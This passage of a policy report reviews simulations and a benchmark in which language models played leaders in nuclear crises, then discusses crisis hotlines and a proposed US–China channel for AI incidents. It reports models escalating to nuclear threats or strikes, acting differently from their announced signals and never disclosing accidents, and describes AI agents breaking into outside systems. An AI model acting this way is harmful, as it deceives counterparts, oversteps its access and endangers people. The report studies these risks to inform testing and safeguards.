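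In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and the models chose differently when details of the scenario changed.

### A tournament of 21 nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more detailed test. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the early Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

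The players chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only a description in words. Nuclear signalling scored 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and full nuclear war 1,000. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
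2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces an intention, the "signal", and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. The program reveals both actions at once and moves territory towards the side that escalated further. A large enough lead wins the game.
5. An action at the level of nuclear signalling or above has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which raises it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended.

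| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching 450 or more (tactical nuclear use) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching 850 or more (strategic threat) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching 1,000 (full nuclear war) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives its headline figure for two different findings. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent. The second figure may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because it covers every score of 450 or more, and the options scored 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side threatened strategic attack before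 anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest move they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above that had a following turn, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them.

### Deadlines, accidents and misjudged opponents

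Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's results differed most between the two conditions. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 per cent of those with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

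Excluding the game it played against itself, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of four open-ended games and all eight games with a deadline. Although the sample is small, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. The deadline may not have caused the difference, however, because Payne used different scenarios for the two groups, and some of those with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as the destruction of the player's government. He accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes.

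Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games. It had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and an accident escalated each choice to full war. The paper's main text makes clear that only Gemini 3 Flash chose full war deliberately, although some footnotes say that GPT-5.2 did too. The instructions prompted players to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever did. Opponents usually took the accidents as signs of aggression or unreliability.

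The accuracy figures overstate how well the models predicted their opponents' moves. A forecast counted as accurate if it scored within 50 points of the actual move, which Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent. But the scores are unevenly spaced. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and a ground offensive scores 70, so a model that expected sanctions and met an invasion still counts as accurate. The measure of whether actions matched signals has the same weakness.

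Some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Near the end of another game, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, shortly before GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes that an accident turned into full nuclear war. In both games, the model had correctly learned its opponent's habits but kept relying on them after the circumstances had changed, a failure that does not show up in an average over hundreds of turns.

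### Did the models or the game cause the escalation?

Payne's rules probably explain part of the result, because they made escalation a good way to play the game. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession usually meant losing ground. Threats against cities gained their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded first use. One briefing also stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

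The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic threat within 16 turns.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closer to isolating the effect of a goal in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, and did so again when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson did only a few runs of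 each version and do not name the model. They also cannot tell whether the lack of assigned goals or the free choice of moves explains why their first two versions were calmer than Payne's games.

Another explanation is that models learn escalation from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public statements, because deterrence depends on enemies believing the threat, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

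*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. By contrast, every one of Payne's games produced a winner.

If goals turn out to be the main cause, that should not reassure buyers of such software, because staff who consult a model during a crisis will usually tell it what their government wants to achieve.

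### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. CSIS and the AI company Scale AI built the benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and released it in December 2026. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

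In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The benchmark has no correct answers. Its main measure is the share of answers that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario counting equally.

That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, so a model that is usually restrained can still be the most likely to give the most dangerous answer.

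The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the pressure it faced. They recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

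The models were also inconsistent. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. However, consistency does not guarantee safety, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios.

Restraint in one area did not predict restraint in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The fixed answer options may have contributed. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14.

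### One model in three tests

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in August 2026 on the last move of a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and nobody could retaliate. Payne's games and the benchmark also included GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across the three tests shows how much the design of a test matters.

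| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move, an order to win and no possible retaliation | 93–100% of answers, depending on scenario and language |
| Payne, with a deadline | A contest for territory that ends on a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Payne, open-ended | A similar contest without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One request for advice, with no score to win | Under 2% of answers |

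The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a question, and Payne's percentages include some threats. But these differences could hardly explain a range from under 2 per cent to nearly 100. No single number describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to recommend nuclear war, so a buyer should distrust any supplier who offers one.

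Small changes in wording also had large effects. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs when it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction telling the model to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language.

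### What the results mean for advice

These experiments matter because a language model can influence the person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A model that mistook a desperate opponent for a bluffing one, as Gemini did, could mislead a leader without ever recommending a strike. People tend to defer to a model's advice, particularly when they cannot check it. The experiments do not predict how a nuclear war would start, since there is no public evidence that any state lets a language model make that decision itself.

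The models in Payne's tournament are now out of date. Touchent's tests included the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test by the blogger Fitoussi (2026), covered Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models in November 2026. In one of his scenarios, a country could save 1,000 of its civilians only by launching a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy was China and in none when it was the United States. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The strike was not nuclear, and a blog post is weaker evidence than a published dataset, but the result suggests that newer models can still react strongly to a country's name. None of these studies covers the most capable models available at the end of 2026, whose behaviour in a nuclear crisis could be better or worse.

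### An acceptance test for a decision-support model

An evaluator should test the complete product that staff will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, since Jensen and colleagues warn that a configured system may behave differently from the bare model. Realistic framing matters too. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A refusal in the middle of a crisis would also be a failure, so evaluators should record refusals. The test should have at least these parts:

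1. **Repeated runs.** Ask every question many times. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs. (This and the other numbers below without a named source are illustrative.) A single run would miss the problem four times out of five, and it would take 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once.
2. **Changed wording.** Swap the countries' names, the order of the options and the language. Compare a menu with free text, and an instruction to win with an instruction to avoid war. A change that should not matter, such as the order of the options, should leave the advice the same. Where a change could matter, specialists should decide beforehand how much difference is reasonable.
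3. **False warnings.** Give the model a convincing report of an attack along with evidence against it. Include accidents by the opponent and, as in the drills for warning staff, real attacks.
4. **Deadlines.** Run the same scenario with and without a time limit and change nothing else, which would settle the question that Payne's design left open.
5. **Forecasts of the opponent.** Score the model's predictions separately for the turns just before a deadline or a major escalation, and count the dangerous misses as well as the average error.

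Payne's first-strike scenario came close to a test with false warnings. The briefing apparently told each player that the other was about to attack, so at the start neither warning was true. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another, Gemini treated the warning as real and started a full nuclear war on turn 4. An evaluator could repeat the scenario hundreds of times, varying only the quality of the intelligence, to check whether a model becomes more cautious as the evidence gets weaker, as a good adviser should.

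Computer time is cheap enough for large samples. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in how often a model recommends nuclear threats, an evaluator would need about 435 runs with a deadline and 435 without one. But as League and Dawson point out, repeating a test a thousand times measures one model's tendency very precisely without showing that the tendency is a bias. The evaluator also needs many different scenarios and something outside the model to compare it with. When the supplier updates the model, the evaluator has to run the tests again.

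Few studies include human players, although they are the obvious comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland without human players, and recommends that policy students or experts play the same game with the same roles and options. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models and groups of American students the same briefings and options in four non-nuclear crises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent in the second round, so a one-round test would have overstated how closely the models matched the students.

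That study seems to have had only one group of students for each country or organisation, so it cannot show how often two groups of people would have disagreed. If human teams match each other only 40 per cent of the time, a model that matches them 35 per cent of the time is behaving much like another team. An acceptance test therefore needs several human teams per role, preferably made up of the officers and officials who would use the product. People also misread opponents, so agreement with these teams does not prove good judgement. Specialists should review the cases where the model and the teams differ, without knowing which answers came from the model.

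Some teams should also play with the model's advice, since the model's answers alone cannot show how that advice affects people. As in the drills, the evaluator should compare these teams with teams working without the model and set the pass marks beforehand. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions that testing a model according to the benchmark's recommended practices does not make it ready to inform national security decisions. A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because a model that recommends a nuclear threat in some runs and restraint in others, on identical evidence, should not be advising anyone during a crisis.

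## Setting up a channel between governments

When a person or a program misreads an opponent, asking the opponent may be the quickest way to correct the mistake. A crisis channel is a dedicated link through which governments can exchange authenticated messages in an emergency. Washington and Moscow had none during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and some of their leaders' messages took hours to arrive. A messenger carried the Soviet ambassador's telegrams to the Western Union office. Lawfare quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as saying that the embassy "could only pray" the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

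Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, collected cases in which official communications broke down. The cases suggest four requirements for a crisis channel:

- It has to reach someone who can act, within minutes. On 11 September 2001, Vladimir Putin called because American nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and the White House could not connect him to President Bush. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, took a call from Putin instead, and recalled him telling her that Russia had cancelled an exercise. A deputy with authority to answer may therefore be enough.
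- It has to prove who is speaking. Two Russian pranksters got through to several Western leaders by pretending to be other politicians.
- It has to survive damage. In 1961 a communications failure cut off Strategic Air Command from NORAD and three early-warning sites, and its officers wondered whether an attack had begun.
- Both ends have to trust it. Many states would rather have a sensitive message fail to arrive than have someone intercept it.

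### The Moscow–Washington link

The idea of a direct link came up as early as 1958 but was not adopted, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). The United States proposed one in December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the link went into service on 30 August.

The link carried written messages, although films show a red telephone. In a crisis call, a leader may say something careless, an interpreter may make a mistake, and the listener may hear a threat in the speaker's tone. With text, each leader could write in his own language and leave the translation to the other side's experts. Both sides had time to consult before they answered and kept an exact record.

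The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. This was necessary because a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. The two governments encrypted messages with random tapes that they used only once, and their embassies delivered the tapes by hand. This kept the messages secret without revealing how either side's cipher machines worked.

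The link's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages. They had not used it in the weeks of rising tension before the war. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later recalled that the American end of the link was in the Pentagon, so the duty officer who received the first message rang him instead of the president.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and asked him to tell those who needed to know. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet or Egyptian officers might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

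On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about an Israeli ceasefire in Syria were "not borne out". He warned that the two powers might clash if the fighting did not stop within hours, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point, but Kosygin meant his message as a threat and could have sent it through his ambassador. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

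The two governments have since replaced the equipment several times.

| Agreed | Change | In service |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Teletype by cable, with radio as a backup | August 1963 |
| 1971 | Satellite links | January 1978 |
| 1984 | Fax, which replaced the teletype | By 1986 |
| 2007 | Computer network with email | January 2008 |

The upgrades made the link faster and more convenient, but its ability to survive a war is doubtful. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that the link might not survive more than a very limited nuclear exchange. The strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. A hotline could therefore fail when leaders most needed it to negotiate an end to the fighting.

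### Notices agreed in advance

A hotline is useful only if someone decides to send a message. Governments make part of that decision in advance when they sign notification agreements, which list events that require a message.

In the Accidents Agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. These duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war.

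The rule on interference is a useful precedent for AI incidents because it covers intrusions whose cause is still unknown. But it applies to interference that a state detects in its own systems. If one country's software broke into the other's warning network, the country whose network was breached would have to send the notice, even though the software's owner might know more about what had happened. A modern agreement should require both countries to notify each other.

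The agreement also leaves each state to judge whether an event is dangerous enough to report. During the false alarm of November 1979, American officers decided within minutes that there was no attack, so they could argue that the event had created no risk of war. But Soviet officers who saw American fighters and the president's airborne command post take off could not have known that the Americans had ruled out an attack. After the false alarm became public, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that there should be no errors in such matters.

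A second agreement, signed in May 1988, covers launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. This notice can help prevent false alarms caused by real rockets that are not part of an attack, which extra sensors cannot correct. The notice still has to reach the radar crews. Norway gave notice of its 1995 research rocket, but it did not reach them.

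These notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as secure links that staff operate around the clock, using short messages in a fixed format. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. The centres handle routine notices, leaving the hotline for the leaders.

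Routine work keeps staff and equipment ready for an emergency. The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia said then that it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that New START expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended the legal duty to send the other notices. Two governments that lose these routine exchanges should replace them with regular drills.

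### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1998 and later added a defence link. In August 2022 Beijing suspended the hotline after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

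In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the special line. Wei did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China declined the call for political reasons, so better equipment would not have helped.

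In an interview with Mishra (2024) for *China*, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, attributed China's wariness of crisis channels partly to a disagreement with Western governments about which military behaviour is risky. At another event, cited by Walker and Wehsener, Zhao said that China also fears opponents will use such channels to spread disinformation. Chinese officials have reportedly also compared the channels to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. Beijing may prefer to keep the risk of an accident as a deterrent, because the United States might send ships close to China's coast if it expected a telephone call to resolve any accident.

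That argument makes some sense for encounters at sea, where one side can choose to stay away. It is much weaker for a false missile warning or a malfunctioning AI agent, because nobody chose to take the risk, so uncertainty does not deter anyone. A channel limited to such accidents might therefore be easier for China to accept than one covering every military incident.

Routing within the Chinese government may also delay messages. Zhao cites reports that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, receives defence messages first and decides which military body should get them. By contrast, a US-China link for space safety lets the American operations centre warn its Chinese counterparts directly about possible satellite collisions. Some proposals would connect regional military commands in the same way. Direct lines would be faster, but a regional commander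 might lack the authority or information to answer a question about nuclear forces.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. According to the Pakistani military, it flew for about seven minutes, about half of that time over Pakistan. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India acknowledged it a day after that. India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

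The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline since 1971, and their foreign ministries also have a link. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately of the missile launch. Press reports citing unnamed officials said that India did not use the hotline between senior commanders. They also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because something about the flight seemed wrong. Neither government has published a record of its calls, so the evidence is incomplete, but it strongly suggests that nobody used the hotline during the incident.

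A call could hardly have reached Pakistan before the missile did, but it could have helped in the following hours, when Pakistan had to decide whether the launch was deliberate and whether more missiles would follow. Walker and Wehsener quote a description of the military line as "noisy and unreliable" for decades, so the equipment might have been another obstacle, although India had two days to find a working line.

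Existing agreements did not clearly require India to notify Pakistan. Under a 2005 agreement, the two countries announce tests of ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this launch was not a test. A 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and India describes the BrahMos as conventional. A Pakistani officer watching the missile on radar could not have seen which category it belonged to. Notification rules should therefore depend on what the other side will see. A country whose missile crosses a border by mistake should have to notify the other side immediately, whatever the missile carries.

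### The CATALINK design

CATALINK is a proposed hotline that could connect all nine nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, developed the idea from meetings it held at Stanford in 2019. No existing hotline connects more than two of the nine states, and many of the 36 possible pairs have no direct line between their leaders or armed forces.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, a message would travel as follows:

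1. Officials from the two countries meet in person beforehand and exchange encryption keys, which are strings of characters that they enter into their devices.
2. In a crisis, a leader or official types a message into a small device called the Puck and selects one or more recipients.
3. The Puck encrypts the message so that only those recipients can read it.
4. A second device, the Broker, chooses a route according to which networks are working, how severe the threat is and what kind of message it is.
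5. If ordinary networks are down, the message can travel over ROCCS, a permanently active mesh network that uses several radio frequencies. In a mesh, each station can relay messages for the others, so traffic can go around a destroyed station.
6. The recipient's Puck decrypts and displays the text. The whole process should take minutes.

Exchanging keys in person is the modern version of delivering tapes through embassies, as governments did in 1963. The key helps prove who is speaking, because someone imitating a leader's voice would not have it. But it identifies only the device, not the person using it. If three governments shared one secret key, any of them could forge a message from another, so each sender would need its own key or digital signature.

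A single event could still disable all the routes. Suppose three routes each have a 20 per cent chance of failing in a war. If they fail independently, all three will be down 0.8 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a large solar storm disables them all, the figure rises to about 5.8 per cent. A designer would have to add a route that the storm could not affect, such as a buried cable.

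No government would accept a sealed device from a rival, so the Institute for Security and Technology would supply only the design. Each state would buy parts from suppliers it trusts and build its own equipment. Anyone can inspect the prototype code. The designers want to keep the program short enough for users to understand every line and to prove mathematically that it does what it should. They also want to invite teams from around the world to attack it before anyone relies on it. Their model is the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, an American encryption method used worldwide because experts everywhere could test it.

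Even with open code, a government could build its Puck badly, or an intelligence service could tamper with the parts. The states would also have to share ownership of ROCCS and agree on repairs and upgrades. The designers intend CATALINK to stay separate from nuclear command systems, though they expect states to connect the Puck and Broker to a few national systems. An intruder could exploit any of these connections, so a cautious state might prefer to have a person retype the message instead.

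Progress has been slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief*, which apparently dates from 2026, lists prototype code, along with financial and political support from Switzerland and Germany. The team is still looking for state supporters and says the system will need most, ideally all, nuclear-armed states. The brief names no nuclear-armed state that has agreed to use the system.

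States' objections are mostly political. Mishra, who works for the institute, says that some of the strongest resistance to multilateral channels comes from a lack of political will. Walker and Wehsener say that states also fear impersonation, foreign hardware and software, and what a counterpart might do with the information it receives. According to Zhao, China prefers private bilateral channels for serious business and uses multilateral meetings mainly for publicity. CATALINK can also work between only two countries, which would avoid that objection. Two willing states could start with a single pair of devices, which would give the project an example to show the others.

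### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for incidents involving AI and, separately, that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so it calls the channel a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

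The announcement followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. It also followed proposals from American and Chinese specialists who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that one of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wanted a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

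The armed forces have discussed their plan but have not yet put it in writing. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, including practical ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, but it was probably only the first since the September summit. Defense-Aerospace published an official release about a first meeting in October 2020, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls the November session the fourth.

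In Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the two militaries also discussed unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The memorandum was still unfinished that month, and differing views within the American government had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. President Xi Jinping proposed a mechanism for crisis communication between the three countries. The joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

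A three-way channel, unlike separate hotlines, would let one government question both of the others in a single message, so that all three had the same text. This could help if a warning system detected a missile from a submarine of unknown nationality. But leaders may be less frank when a third government is reading. Zhao's remark about China's use of multilateral meetings for publicity is a reason for caution about Xi's proposal, which would be more convincing if the three countries named the offices that would send and receive messages.

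### What the AI channel leaves undefined

It is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added little on 10 November, when he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

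Specialists have suggested different definitions of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposes a notice whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more messages, many of them trivial, but Chan's could miss an intrusion into a nuclear network if it had not yet caused damage.

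Two levels of notification would solve much of this problem. Technical staff could exchange notices of ordinary break-ins during working hours, which would also give them practice. Any incident that reached nuclear command, missile warning or the communications that serve them would require an immediate alert, even if it did no damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, similarly says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The stakes are high because the 2022 American nuclear policy review, as Al-Sayed reads it, leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

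Governments also have to learn about an incident before they can report it. Under an arms treaty, a state reports on its own missiles, but private companies develop the most advanced AI. Al-Sayed points out that some recent intrusions came to light only because companies reported them voluntarily. She argues that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. "Pointless" is too strong, since a government could still use the channel to ask about an intrusion it had discovered itself. But Triolo agrees that both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

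The table shows why the arrangements at each end matter more than the speed of the link. All the times are illustrative.

| Step | Improvised | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| The company recognises the incident and tells its government | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Officials decide to notify the other side | 30 | 4 |
| Staff write and translate the message | 20 | 3 |
| The link delivers it and the receiver authenticates it | 2 | 2 |
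| The receiving office gets it to the officer briefing the leader | 20 | 4 |
| **Total** | **132 minutes** | **18 minutes** |

In the earlier timed scenario, 24 minutes passed between the AI agents' intrusion and the leader's briefing. The prepared message would arrive six minutes before the briefing, and the improvised one almost two hours after it. An instant link would speed up the improvised message by only two minutes. Most of the time saved by preparation comes from a company that knows whom to call, a duty officer with standing authority to send a first notice, and a form that translators prepared in peacetime.

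The least settled matter is what each side must disclose, partly because disclosure may help a competitor. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations connected with the research institute IAPS, proposes a light but formal system for sharing information about incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) stresses that the September arrangement has no enforcement or verification and is best understood as a voluntary confidence-building measure. The arrangement's value will therefore depend on how the two governments respond to the first embarrassing incident.

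### A sample first message

The message below is invented. It uses the earlier scenario, in which states A and B are fighting a limited conventional war and AI agents from a company in A enter a ground station in B at 3:00. A sends the message at 3:12.

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | A-01, sent 3:12 | B can tell if a message is missing or repeated |
| Sender | Duty officer, A's crisis centre, under standing authority from the head of government | B knows that this is an official statement |
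| What happened | Since about 3:00, AI agents run by a company in our country have had access to your northern ground station | B can match the message to the outage it has noticed |
| Status | Unauthorised. Under investigation | A fixed choice of words leaves less room for mistranslation |
| What we know | Confirmed: the agents entered this station. Unknown: why they did so, and whether they entered other systems | A later correction will not look like a lie |
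| Nuclear forces | We have given no order to use nuclear weapons. Our alert level has not changed since it rose at 1:30 | This answers B's most urgent question |
| Action taken | The company cut off the agents at 3:09. Message A-02 will list the passwords they took | B can check both statements |
| Request | Please confirm that you have received this, and tell us about any activity after 3:09 | A learns whether its measures worked |
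| Next message | By 3:20, even if we have nothing new | B knows how long to wait before worrying about silence |

The status field offers only a few choices. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* mentions three in its account of Jiang's proposal: accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A false statement in the first message would discredit all the later ones, and "unauthorised" is a strong claim to make after 12 minutes. A sender who has not yet checked with the military and intelligence services should therefore choose "under investigation".

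The message leaves out how the agents got in, which model they used and who is to blame. B does not need to know these things in the next ten minutes, and arguing about them would delay the message. It also makes no demands. Johnson's note about the *Liberty* was much the same. He told Kosygin what had happened, what American aircraft were doing and whom to tell.

The sender also has to know what its own forces are about to do. In the scenario, A fires six conventional missiles at 3:20, eight minutes after this message. B's leaders could easily conclude that the message was a trick to make them hesitate. A's crisis centre should therefore have a direct line to its military operations staff and the authority to ask for a delay. If A launched the missiles anyway, it would need to tell B in a second message that they carried conventional warheads, and B would have little reason to believe it.

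### Deception, silence and secrets

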